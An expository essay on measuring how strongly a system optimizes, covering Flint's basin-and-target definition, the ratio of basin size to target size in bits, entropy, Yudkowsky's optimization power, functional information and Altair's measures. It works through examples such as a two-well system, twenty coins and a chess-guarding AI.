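# Measuring optimization by basin size, target size, tolerated perturbations and speed

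## Optimizing systems, basins and targets

An optimizing system is a system that moves from many different starting states into a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A ball let go anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. A building crew with a blueprint ends up with the house on the blueprint even if somebody takes down a wall overnight, because the crew rebuilds it. Alex Flint, who works on AI safety, proposed the definition in 2020 because he wanted to know what a program that minimizes a function and a team of people at work have in common. His definition is based on where the whole system goes, builders and bricks together, without referring to minds or intentions.

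Flint says this is very close to an existing mathematical concept, a dynamical system with an attractor. (Dynamical systems theory studies how a state changes over time under a fixed rule.) Since the 1970s, ecologists have tried to measure how firmly a system holds to an attractor, mostly under the name of resilience, and researchers in other applied fields have joined them. The definition alone doesn't provide a number for how strongly a system optimizes, but anyone who wants one can borrow from the many measures developed in these fields.

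### States, basins and sizes

The state of a system is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to fix what happens next. The state space is the set of all states the modelled system can be in. A very small example will do for most purposes. Let the state be a single number x between −2 and 2, and let it change at the rate

x' = x − x³

where x' means the rate of change of x. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.375, so x rises. At x = 1.5 it is −1.875, so x falls. At exactly −1, 0 and 1 the rate is zero and nothing moves. Every state above 0 therefore flows towards 1, and every state below 0 flows towards −1. The state 0 itself is like a pencil balanced on its point: it stays there only as long as nothing touches it. One can picture two valleys with their bottoms at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them, which is why the example goes by the name of the two-well system. At both ends of the interval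 the motion points inwards, so no state ever leaves.

A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given starting point. The trajectory from 0.5 rises toward 1, getting arbitrarily close but never reaching it.

What goes into the state matters more than it may seem. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, discuss a mechanical relative of the two-well system, the Duffing oscillator, in which the same force x − x³ acts on a moving mass that also feels friction. Here the state has to include the velocity as well as the position. A mass at 0.5 that is moving fast enough to the left can cross the ridge and settle at −1, while a mass at rest in the same place settles at 1. Somebody who recorded only positions would see identical starts with different endings. (The two-well system is what remains when friction is so heavy that momentum no longer counts.)

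An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in or near. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines an attractor's basin as the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to the attractor as time goes to infinity. In the two-well system, the point 1 is an attractor, and its basin is the interval (0, 2].

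Mathematicians do not fully agree on what counts as an attractor, and this affects how attractors are measured. Krakovská and colleagues describe a system in the plane whose trajectories, from almost anywhere within distance 3 of the centre, spiral onto a circle of radius 1. Their definition allows either the circle or the whole disc inside it to be the attractor. The two basins differ only by the centre point, but the disc has an area and the circle has none. The two-well system allows a similar choice, because the whole interval from −1 to 1 also satisfies their definition, with the entire state space as its basin. Some authors rule out such cases by requiring that an attractor contain no smaller attractor. Morr and colleagues do not require this and leave the choice to whoever knows the physical system.

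The target set is the set of states towards which someone describes the system as optimizing. For the two-well system, let it be the interval [0.99, 1.01], which allows a margin of 0.01 around 1 because trajectories reach 1 only in the limit. From any state in (0, 2], the system enters this interval in finite time and stays there. The equation does not determine the margin, and someone who needed less or more precision would choose a different one.

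A perturbation is an outside change to the state, or to something that governs how the state behaves. Krakovská and colleagues separate three sorts, which are easy to tell apart in the two-well system:

- Someone moves the state once. Shift x from 1 to 0.3 and it comes back; shift it to −0.3 and it ends at −1.
- Someone keeps pushing, regularly or at random, while the system is trying to settle. Shoves that are harmless one at a time can add up if there is no time to recover between them.
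- Someone changes the rule. Subtract 0.5 from the rate, so that x' = x − x³ − 0.5, and the right-hand valley disappears. Every state then ends up near −1.19, including those that were sitting quietly at 1.

To say that a basin is large or a target small, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to sets of states. Length, area, a count and a probability are all measures. The basin (0, 2] has length 2, but its probability is one half if the starting state is drawn at random from the whole interval, with every point equally likely. Morr and colleagues prefer probabilities because real disturbances tend to cluster around the attractor, and plain volume gives equal weight to states that no likely disturbance would produce.

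### Flint's definition and its edges

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards one of a set of target states from any state in a larger set, the basin, and keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations. He calls the states "configurations" and means physical ones. When a computer searches for the minimum of a function, each state is an arrangement of the computer's atoms, and the number it is adjusting is only a small part of that state. Flint insists on physical states so that nobody studies an inert object that something outside the model is optimizing.

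The definition excludes some systems. Moving billiard balls always come to rest, but nudging one changes where they stop, so Flint finds no fixed set of targets. A satellite pushed out of its orbit stays in the new one. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but a water molecule placed outside does not return, and the target set (all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin. The universe drifts towards maximum entropy, roughly the state of greatest disorder. Since nearly all arrangements of matter are at or close to that state, the target fills almost the entire basin, and Flint calls the universe at most an "extremely weak optimizing system".

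One reader of the essay argued that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system knocked to another state within its basin will, by definition, still reach the target. That is right for a single displacement of the state. It is wrong for a change of rule, like the subtracted 0.5 above, at least as long as the state space contains only x. If the state space is enlarged to include the rule, as Flint does when he counts the atoms of the computer, the objection largely holds again. Which one-off changes the system tolerates then depends on how far the basin extends in a much bigger space.

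Another reader objected that some optimizers do not improve anything step by step. A program can find the minimum of a suitable function by solving an equation once, without starting from a guess. In reply to the same objection, a third reader pointed out that the computer still passes through a sequence of physical states, so there is a trajectory. But Flint also requires an optimizing system to recover from disturbances. If someone overwrites a line of the algebra halfway through, the one-shot program will usually print a wrong answer, whereas a program that keeps correcting its guess will recover. By his definition, the one-shot program is at best a fragile optimizing system, even if its answers are good. People who call anything that finds optima an "optimizer" will think he is defining something else.

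Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so none of Flint's examples stays at its target permanently. He suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or asking only about behaviour up to some time T. The Dovetail research group, which works on the theory of agents, similarly notes in its wiki page *Defining optimization* that optimization can only be temporary in systems whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space.

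The same page opens by saying that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Most proposed definitions, including Flint's, also cover uninteresting cases, such as a ball rolling downhill or a metal bar whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. Dovetail counts these simple attractors as optimizers and reserves the word "agent" for more interesting cases. That seems right if the aim is measurement, because a measure of optimization should work on weak optimizers as well as strong ones. If balls and metal bars qualify, how much a system optimizes becomes a more interesting question than whether it does.

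### The ball, with and without a robot

Flint uses a pair of examples to argue that optimization comes in degrees. The first is a ball rolling down into a valley. It will still end up at the bottom if someone moves it or changes its velocity on the way, but a cube in its place would not. The second example adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball alone, but a sufficiently capable robot would lift it over, so Flint calls the system with the robot more robust. He then imagines a sequence of systems between these two, each able to absorb a somewhat wider set of perturbations, and infers that there is no sharp line between optimizing and not optimizing.

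Flint describes the same basin for both systems (every position of the ball in the valley), and they also share a target. Any score computed from those two sets alone would be the same with or without the robot. The robot's contribution appears only in the list of disturbances that the system survives.

The robot also adds weaknesses. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory may stop it, and flipping the sign of a crucial calculation may make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. Flint explicitly acknowledges that the system with the robot has more ways to fail from a microscopic change than the ball alone. His examples therefore support the claim that robustness varies from system to system. They give less support to the idea of a single gradient of robustness, because the robot makes the system more robust to some changes and less robust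 to others. Ranking the two systems requires deciding how much a barrier in the valley counts against a flipped bit, and Flint doesn't say how to weigh them.

### What Flint quantified, and what he left open

Flint lists three ways to quantify optimizing systems. The main one is robustness, which is how many dimensions one can perturb the system along without altering its tendency, and how large a perturbation it can absorb along them. His example is a self-driving car that still gets through the city if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory. Duality is how far one can separate the optimizing part from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot with a vase but impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

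These measurements are not fully defined. Flint does not explain how to count the dimensions of a perturbation, or what units to use to compare moving a car with altering its memory.

Flint is even vaguer about size. He says the target set must be small relative to the basin, but gives no formula or threshold. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, complained that there are "no criteria or rationale for their extent and relative size". She returned to the capped bottle and imagined it in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that all the water eventually ends up inside. The system fails Flint's test if the basin is "all the water already in the bottle" and passes if it is "the water anywhere in the room", even though the molecules behave identically in both cases. Dynamical systems theory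 answers part of her objection, because it defines the basin as every state that leads to the target. With her one-way cap, that means the whole room. The choice of target and state space remains open, as does how small the target must be relative to the basin.

Readers soon suggested ways to quantify optimization. One asked whether a system would still qualify as optimizing if its target set had just one state fewer than the whole space, and wondered about taking a ratio of measures. Another raised the case of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, where nothing ever happens. Flint replied that comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin shows how strongly a system optimizes. For the rock the two are equal, so the degree of optimization is zero. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, considered cases where adding an object to an environment produces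 an optimizing system. He suggested scoring the object by how robust the resulting system is to perturbations and how quickly it reaches the target.

Researchers on resilience had arrived at similar questions from the other side. Krakovská and colleagues sort 22 indicators into two families, one concerned with how long a system takes to recover from a disturbance and the other with how large a disturbance it can take and still return. Put together with the suggestions of Flint and his readers, they leave four quantities to examine:

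- the size ratio, which is the size of the basin divided by the size of the target set, usually as a logarithm
- the range of perturbations that the system tolerates, meaning which things one can change, and by how much, before it stops heading for the target
- the worst-case tolerance, which for a single shock to the state is the smallest displacement from the attractor that prevents a return (Morr and colleagues call it the minimal critical shock)
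- the speed, or how long a trajectory takes to come within a stated distance of the attractor

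## The ratio of basin size to target size

The size ratio needs less information than the other three quantities: just two sets and a way to measure them. With the logarithm taken to base 2, it gives a score in bits:

score = log₂(size of basin / size of target set)

A score of one bit means that the target is half the size of the basin, and each additional bit halves that fraction. In the two-well system, the basin (0, 2] has length 2 and the target set [0.99, 1.01] has length 0.02. The ratio is 100, so the score is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

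The score of 6.64 bits depends on using length as the measure and on the margin of 0.01. With no margin, the target would be a single point of length zero, and the score would be infinite. The score doesn't depend on what happens between start and finish, so it would be the same if x moved a thousand times faster or took a detour.

### Three ratios from the same sets

It is easy to confuse the basin-to-target ratio with two others, because all three use the same few sets.

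One ratio divides the size of the whole state space by the size of the target. In the two-well system, the state space is the interval from −2 to 2, which has length 4, so this ratio is 200, or 7.64 bits. It is close to a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, set out in *Optimization* (2008) and more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The other ratio divides the size of the basin by the size of the whole space, which gives 2/4, or one half. This ratio is usually called basin stability. It is the probability that a state drawn from a stated distribution (in this case a uniform one) lies in the basin.

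The bits from the whole space to the target equal the bits from the whole space to the basin plus the bits from the basin to the target, which here is 7.64 = 1 + 6.64. With a single copy of the system, 7.64 and 6.64 are close enough that confusing them does little harm. A larger system could consist of twenty independent copies and count as having reached its target only if all twenty are within 0.01 of 1.

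| Ratio | Question it answers | One copy | Twenty copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin to target | Among starts that arrive, how much does the range of possible states narrow? | 6.64 bits | 133 bits |
| Whole space to target | How surprising would it be to find a randomly chosen state in the target? | 7.64 bits | 153 bits |
| Basin to whole space | How likely is a random start to arrive? | 0.5 | about one in a million |

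Judged by the top row alone, the twenty copies are an enormously stronger optimizing system than the single one, even though the bottom row shows that they almost never work. Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. A random start puts about ten of the twenty copies in the wrong valley, and the 133 bits apply only to the rare starts that put none there.

If each copy may instead settle in either valley, within 0.01 of −1 or 1, the target for one copy doubles in length to 0.04. The basin is now the whole interval except the point 0, so its length is 4. The ratio is still 100, and twenty copies still score 133 bits, but practically every start now succeeds. When only one valley counted, a random start would land in the basin once in a million tries. Flint wanted the basin to be broad as well as larger than the target, but the ratio measures only how much larger than the target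 it is.

The twenty copies together score 133 bits, which is 20 × 6.64. When parts of a system are independent, the size of a combined set is the product of the sizes of its parts, and logarithms turn products into sums. This is the main convenience of working in bits, but it relies on two conditions. First, the parts must be independent. If a rigid rod joined two copies so that their positions were always equal, a single number would describe both, and the pair would score 6.64 bits rather than 13.29. Second, the combined target must require every part to reach its own target. If it were enough for any fifteen of the twenty to do so, the total would no longer equal the sum of the parts' bits.

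### The ratio as a fall in entropy

There is a reason to prefer the logarithm besides convenience. Entropy, in information theory, is a measure in bits of how uncertain a state is. If the state is equally likely to be anywhere in some set, its entropy is log₂ of the set's size, and no other distribution over that set has a higher entropy. The link to the score takes three steps:

1. Start the system at a random point of the basin, with every point equally likely. The entropy is log₂(size of basin).
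2. Wait until every trajectory has entered the target set. Whatever the distribution is by then, it lies inside the target, so its entropy is at most log₂(size of target set).
3. Subtract. The entropy has fallen by at least log₂(size of basin / size of target set), which is the score.

In the two-well system, the entropy starts at log₂ 2 = 1 bit and ends at or below log₂ 0.02 = −5.64 bits. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, and only the difference is meaningful. Step 2 never completely finishes, because points that start very close to the ridge at 0 can take arbitrarily long to reach the target. But after ten units of time, all but about 0.016% of the basin has reached it, and the remainder weakens the bound by only about 0.003 bits.

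The words "at least" matter more, because the score leaves out what happens after trajectories enter the target. They keep approaching 1, and near 1 the distribution loses a further 2.9 bits of entropy per unit of time, indefinitely. Whoever chose the margin of 0.01 decided that this further narrowing doesn't count.

The assumption of a uniform start is also necessary, because convergence lowers entropy for the basin as a whole but not necessarily right away for every group of starts inside it. Near the ridge, neighbouring trajectories move apart before they come together. A very narrow cluster of starts at 0.001 is nearly twenty times as wide when it reaches 0.99, so its entropy has risen by about 4.3 bits by the time it enters the target.

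Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* describes optimization as this kind of convergence and points out that it can't happen to a complete closed system, because reversible laws never send two different states to the same state. In classical mechanics, they also preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. If all the states that started in the basin are in the target at some later moment, they still take up as much room as they did at the start, so the target must be at least as large as the basin. The score of the complete system therefore can't be above zero.

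This is a problem for Flint, who wants the state to include every atom in a sealed chamber. One reader of his essay raised a similar objection, using the example of a chamber of dirt, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, then a growing mushroom should be too, yet the contents of the chamber gain entropy as the mushroom grows. The score is positive only if the basin and target sizes refer to part of what is in the chamber, such as the arrangement of the larger pieces, and leave out the waste heat. Flint describes his targets in such terms (a finished house, a full-grown tree), so his examples still work, but his rule that the state must include every atom needs loosening.

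Daniel C lists three possibilities for the entropy that one part of a system loses. It can go into the surroundings as waste heat, into the memory of whatever is doing the steering, or nowhere, if that memory already held a copy of the information it erases from that part. Yudkowsky gives an example of the first in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Somebody forces a switch to 1 without knowing whether it was at 0 or 1. This reduces two possible states to one, which is a score of one bit, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least one bit of entropy to appear elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of heat.

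Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) compares open-loop controllers, which act without measuring the system, with closed-loop controllers, which measure it first. It proves that measuring can increase the removable entropy by at most the information the controller has obtained. Their longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2001), states this limit as at most one bit of extra reduction for each bit gathered. The right-hand valley of the two-well system gets its 6.64 bits without anything measuring x, so a high score is not evidence that anything in the system senses its position. Only a larger fall in entropy than the best unmeasured action could achieve would be evidence of sensing.

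### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky starts from an outcome, not a basin. He also replaces the target set with a preference ordering, a ranking of all states from worst to best. The calculation in *Optimization* goes like this:

1. Choose a measure on the state space. If there are finitely many states, counting them will do.
2. Take the state that actually came about, and collect every state that ranks at least as high.
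3. Divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. This is the chance that a random pick would do as well.
4. Take the reciprocal and then the logarithm to base 2.

An outcome scores about 20 bits if only one random pick in a million would do at least as well. In the two-well system, suppose we rank states by how close they are to 1, and x has reached 0.99. The states that do at least as well are those in [0.99, 1.01], which is 1/200 of the whole interval, so the outcome scores 7.64 bits. A little later, x reaches 0.999 and the score is 10.97 bits. This measure requires a ranking of states but not a choice of margin, because the outcome sets the boundary of the target.

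Biologists reached the same formula in a different way. Jack Szostak introduced "functional information" in 2003, and in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007) developed it as a measure of complexity. It is minus log₂ of the fraction of a system's configurations that perform some function to at least a given level. Their most accessible example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 strings, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring the fire brigade to roughly the right place. There are 26¹⁰ possible strings, so the functional information is log₂(26¹⁰/1,000), or 37 bits (the paper gives 36). The worst string scores zero. If only one string worked, it would score the maximum, 47 bits.

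Functional information shares the weaknesses of Yudkowsky's measure. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose as a law of nature that functional information increases whenever many configurations undergo selection for some function. They concede that nobody can yet calculate it for most complex evolving systems, because that requires knowing how well every possible configuration would perform. They also note that it can increase either because the system performs its function better or because the space of possible configurations expands, so the number of bits can rise without any improvement in function.

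Yudkowsky interprets his score as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable such a good outcome would be without an optimizer. He argues that a high score is therefore strong evidence that an optimizer is present. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the vicinity would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though only one random outcome in 1,024 would be as good. The objection is correct, so using the score as evidence also requires an estimate of what an optimizer would have produced.

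The ranking can also cause problems, because it can be chosen to fit any outcome. Thirty coin flips always produce some string, and if a mind had wanted exactly that string, the outcome would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the whole account of events. This description doesn't shorten the account of a random string, because stating the preference takes as long as stating the string.

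Other readers complained that the score leaves out effort. One wrote that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if trials, time and resources aren't counted. Yudkowsky does propose dividing the score by the resources used. He calls the result intelligence and keeps "optimization power" for the undivided number. A similar complaint about a later article, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023), uses the example of two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first earns vastly more bits. The same complaint applies to the basin-to-target ratio, because it also compares sizes.

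### Absolute and relative optimization

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, took over Yudkowsky's formula and added time to it. He calls the score of a single state its absolute optimization. His simplest example has eight equally likely states, ranked from x₀ at the bottom to x₇ at the top. The chance that a random state ranks at least as high as xᵢ is 1 − i/8, which gives the following scores:

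| State | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute optimization (bits) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.42 | 2 | 3 |

Steps near the top gain more bits. Moving from x₀ to x₁ gains 0.19 bits, while moving from x₆ to x₇ gains 1 bit, because it halves the number of states at least as good as the current one.

Relative optimization is the difference between two such scores. For a system that goes from state x to state y, it is log₂(pₓ/p_y), where pₓ is the probability of a state at least as good as x, and p_y is the same probability for y. It is zero if the state doesn't change and negative if y is worse than x. In the two-well system, again ranked by closeness to 1, a trajectory from 0.5 to 0.99 gains 7.64 − 2 = 5.64 bits. One that starts at −0.5 and settles at −1 loses about a quarter of a bit.

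The log ratio of basin size to target size is a special case of the gain in absolute optimization along a trajectory. Suppose the trajectory starts at 2, the outer end of the basin. The states at least as close to 1 as this one fill the interval [0, 2], half the space, so its absolute optimization is 1 bit. The trajectory reaches the edge of the target at 1.01, which scores 7.64 bits. The gain is 6.64 bits, which equals the log ratio. The two are equal because every state in the basin is at least as close to 1 as any state outside it. If some states outside the basin ranked above some inside it, the gain and the log ratio would generally differ.

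### From one outcome to many starts

Yudkowsky's measure and Altair's relative optimization both score a single event. Flint's definition concerns a disposition, what the system would do from many different starts, and a system can have a high score for one event without any such disposition. Take a system in which nothing ever moves, so that x' = 0 everywhere, and suppose that x happens to be at 1. By Yudkowsky's measure the outcome is infinitely good. The basin-to-target score is zero, because no state outside the target ever gets in. (Altair's relative optimization is zero too, which is one thing he gains by bringing in time.)

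A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* made nearly the same point using hills, with outcomes ranked by height. The reader compared a climber who reaches the top of a lone hill with one who finds the highest peak among many. If both peaks are equally rare in their landscapes, both outcomes get the same number of bits, though the second seems the greater feat. The two peaks differ in the size of their basins. A climber who only walks uphill will reach the top of the lone hill from anywhere, but will reach the highest of many peaks only by starting on its slopes. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only how small the target is, and that measuring impressiveness would need a more complicated construction.

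Some measures fall between scoring an event and scoring a disposition. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging Yudkowsky's measure over the action's possible outcomes. An action with an even chance of the best or the worst of eight outcomes would get (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 bits. This average allows for luck after the action, but it still describes one choice in one situation.

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair averages relative optimization over a set of starting states. He subtracts this average from the relative optimization of one trajectory to get what he calls counterfactual optimization, which measures how much better that trajectory did than the system does by default. For example, suppose we rank states in the two-well system only by whether they are in the target. A trajectory from 0.5 into the target then gains 7.64 bits. The average over all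 starts in the interval is 3.78 bits, because just under half of them enter the target from outside, so the trajectory from 0.5 beats the default by 3.86 bits. If the average covers only starts in the basin, nearly all of them gain 7.64 bits, and the advantage shrinks to less than a tenth of a bit.

If every starting point converges, subtracting the baseline average leaves the system with no credit for convergence, yet convergence from everywhere is what Flint means by optimization. The average itself, taken over the whole state space, is a fairly good score for a disposition, because it is high only if the target is small and many starting points reach it. It is about 0.00015 bits for the twenty copies that must all reach 1 and 133 bits for the twenty that may settle in either valley, so it separates two systems that the basin-to-target ratio could not. Its drawback is that it depends on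 the whole state space, including regions that no one expects the system to visit.

### Unlike systems with equal scores

A score of zero seems right for Flint's rock and his capped bottle, where basin and target coincide. It seems less right for an example from one of his readers, in which a very capable AI wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and loses interest once somebody disturbs the pieces. The AI might protect the pieces from thieves, earthquakes and cats, but no state with the pieces out of place leads back to the target, so the basin is no larger than the target and the score is again zero. The AI is good at preventing departures from the target, which the ratio does not measure.

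Flint's example of a universe approaching maximum entropy is similar. If only one in a million of the universe's possible states lay outside the target, the score would be about 0.0000014 bits. The drift towards equilibrium is about as dependable as anything in physics, but dependability doesn't raise the score when the target contains nearly every possible state.

Two systems can also have the same ratio but differ in scale. A system that goes from 1,000 states to 10 scores 6.64 bits, as do one that goes from 1,000,000 to 10,000 and the two-well system. An observer who knows that the first system has reached its target still has 3.3 bits of uncertainty about its state, compared with 13.3 bits for the second. If both live in a space of a million states, the second converges from every start and the first from only one in a thousand, but the first has a target a thousand times smaller. Reporting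 basin stability beside the score would show this difference, but it would not settle which system optimizes more strongly, because that depends on whether one cares more about a large basin or a small target.

The score also doesn't depend on where in the basin the target lies. If the rule is changed so that the basin is still (0, 2] but the attractor is at 0.1, with the same margin of 0.01 around it, the score is still 6.64 bits. However, a push of 0.1 to the left is now enough to stop the system from coming back, whereas the original two-well system needed a push of 1.

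## Choosing the target set

The score depends on the target's size but not on its position within the basin. Without a margin, the two-well system scores infinitely many bits, because its attractor is a single point, which has zero length. Every point attractor in a continuous space also gets an infinite score, however weakly it attracts, so these scores can't be used to rank systems.

### Tolerance and dimension

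Allowing a tolerance around the attractor, like the 0.01 used so far, avoids this. If the tolerance is ε, the target in the two-well system has length 2ε and the score is log₂(2/(2ε)), or log₂(1/ε). But the score can then always be raised by choosing a smaller tolerance, without changing the system. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, raises the score from 6.64 bits to 13.29.

How fast the score grows depends on two dimensions, that of the state space (D) and that of the attractor (d, which is 0 for a point and 1 for a curve). The states within ε of the attractor form a thin layer around it. The layer runs along the attractor in d directions and has a thickness proportional to ε in the other D − d, so its volume is roughly c × ε^(D−d), where c depends on the attractor's size and shape. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

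score ≈ log₂(volume of basin / c) + (D − d) × log₂(1/ε)

Making the tolerance ten times tighter therefore adds 3.32 bits for each dimension the space has beyond those of the attractor. For the twenty copies of the two-well system, whose attractor is a single point in a twenty-dimensional space, this adds 66 bits.

Krakovská and colleagues describe a system in the plane that follows the same rule. Its attractor is a circle of radius 1, and its basin has radius 3. The basin has area 9π and the ring within ε of the circle has area 4πε, so the score is 7.81 bits at a tolerance of 0.01 and 14.46 at 0.0001. The score rises by the same amount as in the two-well system, because D − d is 1 in both. If the whole disc inside the circle counts as the attractor, D − d is 0, and the score is about 3.1 bits at a tolerance of 0.01 and 3.2 at 0.0001.

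When D − d differs between two systems, the tolerance can decide which of them scores higher. Compare the circle with a point attractor in the plane that has a small basin, of radius 0.2:

| Tolerance | Circle, basin of radius 3 | Point, basin of radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.49 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 0.01 | 7.81 bits | 8.64 bits |
| 0.001 | 11.14 bits | 15.29 bits |

A fair comparison must use the same tolerance, in the same units of distance, for both systems. If D − d is also the same for both, the gap between their scores doesn't depend on the tolerance (the circle scores 1.17 bits higher than the two-well system at every tolerance). If D − d differs, the ranking applies only to the tolerance used to calculate it.

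The tolerance has to come from something other than the basin's width, such as the precision a user needs or the amount of noise. Making it a fixed share of the width, to treat large and small systems equally, gives every point attractor in one dimension the same score. For example, a tolerance of 0.5% of the width on either side of the attractor always makes the target 1% of the basin, so the score is always 6.64 bits. Weak random noise can suggest a tolerance because it spreads the state into a small cloud around the attractor, and a tolerance much finer than the cloud is of little use.

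### Goals that no small set captures

Some systems move in a direction but have no end state to reach. Flint gives the example of a person working to make money, and notes that the target, a high bank balance, has no upper bound. A reader of his essay suggested the goal of travelling as fast as possible. However fast the traveller goes, they will try to go faster, so no state can serve as the target.

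If the target is every speed above a threshold and size means length, the target and the basin are both infinitely large, so their ratio is undefined. Measuring size with a reference distribution avoids this. A reference distribution is a probability distribution over states, often meant to describe what happens without optimization. Suppose that, under this distribution, the chance of going at least a given speed halves with every extra 10 km/h. For a vehicle that accelerates from any starting speed, the target "at least 100 km/h" then scores 10 bits, and "at least 200 km/h" scores 20. The vehicle eventually passes every threshold, so it has no single score, but it does have a rate. If it gains 5 km/h each second, it gains half a bit each second.

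Maintenance goals have the opposite problem, because the AI guarding its chess set starts at its target and so scores zero. This is partly because the state so far includes only the pieces. If it also includes the surroundings, such as a thief at the door or a cat about to jump, there are many states where the pieces start in place but don't stay there. Suppose an unguarded chess set would survive the next year in one in a thousand of the states where the pieces start in place, and a guarded one in half of them. The AI then makes 500 times as many starting states safe, which is worth about 9 bits.

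The same calculation also gives credit to a bottle cap, because a capped bottle keeps its water from many more starting states than an open one. *Defining optimization* lists the cap among the difficult cases for a similar reason. Adding a cap is a very small change to the system that greatly reduces the range of future states, yet few people would call the cap an optimizer. A measure based on size alone seems unable to credit the AI for guarding the pieces without also crediting the cap for guarding the water. The AI copes with a greater variety of threats, but that is a difference in tolerated perturbations rather than in size.

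### Ranking states instead

Several readers suggested that Flint replace the target set with a ranking of states or a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is. A system would then count as optimizing if it reliably moved to better states. This definition covers money and speed, and it also allows for near misses. A system that produces as many dogs as it can should presumably still count as optimizing if it ends up one dog short of the maximum, but it would not count if the target set contained only the maximum.

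Flint worried that every system would qualify as an optimizer, since some ranking always fits the outcome. One could require the ranking to have a short description, but he was uneasy about that too. He wanted the definition to pick out systems that recover from perturbations, and wasn't sure how to express this with a ranking alone.

A bare ranking also contains too little information to measure optimization. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of Dovetail's wiki, a ranking is enough to tell whether a trajectory is going up, but comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize would typically require a probability measure or a utility function. *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, which came out of a 2024 research camp on AI safety, gives an example with two agents whose outcomes depend on chance. The first reaches the best or the third-best state with equal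 probability. The second reaches the second-best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best otherwise. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 5 and 0, the first agent averages 7.5 and the second 8.91. If they are worth 10, 5, 4 and 0, the averages are 7 and 4.95. Both sets of values agree with the ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which agent does better on average.

Altair's bits of absolute optimization would settle the comparison (with eight equally likely states, the first agent averages 2.21 bits and the second 1.99), but they assign a number to each state, so they are effectively a utility function. The article concludes that this casts doubt on how useful a ranking is by itself. A target set has an advantage because it amounts to a utility function with only two values, so each agent's score is its chance of reaching the target. The choice of target still matters. The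 first agent scores higher (0.5 to 0) if only the best state counts, but the second does (0.99 to 0.5) if the top two count.

Time raises a similar difficulty, because without numbers one can't average how good the states along a trajectory were, only pick out the best, the worst or the median. Requiring each state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude systems that get worse for a while before they improve, such as the Duffing oscillator with light friction, where the mass overshoots 1 and swings back and forth before it settles. A commenter on the article saw no need to combine states, since anything about the past that matters to an agent, such as a memory, is part of its later state. But one would still have to decide how much later to look.

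### Targets declared afterwards

Some of the systems that Flint excludes count as optimizing systems under a different target. The researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory pointed out that a satellite reliably becomes wreckage on the Earth's surface, because drag brings it down unless a push sends it out of orbit altogether. With wreckage as the target, the satellite is an optimizing system like the ball in the valley. If the satellite has rockets to hold its orbit, the orbit can be the target again, and drag is then a perturbation.

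Billiard balls also qualify as an optimizing system if the target is to be at rest, because they always stop somewhere. If speeds range up to 5 m/s and anything below 0.01 m/s counts as rest, the target covers 1/250,000 of each ball's possible velocities. That is 17.9 bits per ball, or 179 bits for ten balls.

A tailored target is one that somebody fits to an outcome after seeing it, so that any outcome looks like a success. In a continuous space, as Altair notes in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, ranking the exact final state at the top gives infinitely many bits of optimization. The basin-to-target ratio offers some protection because the target has to include the end of every trajectory that starts in the basin, but this protection disappears when only one trajectory is available.

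Yudkowsky's requirement that a stated preference must shorten the account of events suggests a correction, which is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the target. Take twenty coins on a tray, which have 2²⁰ possible arrangements. One machine turns every coin to heads. Another turns them to an arrangement that somebody once got by tossing them. Each machine takes every starting arrangement to a single final one, so both score 20 bits. To apply the correction, we need a code for describing arrangements:

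- A description starting with 0 means that all the coins show the same face, and one more bit gives the face.
- A description starting with 1 lists the coins one by one.

Describing all heads takes 2 bits, which leaves a corrected score of 18. Describing the tossed arrangement takes 21 bits, which leaves −1. These scores depend on the choice of code, even though they look right. A different code could give the two short descriptions to the tossed arrangement and its exact opposite, and the machines would swap scores.

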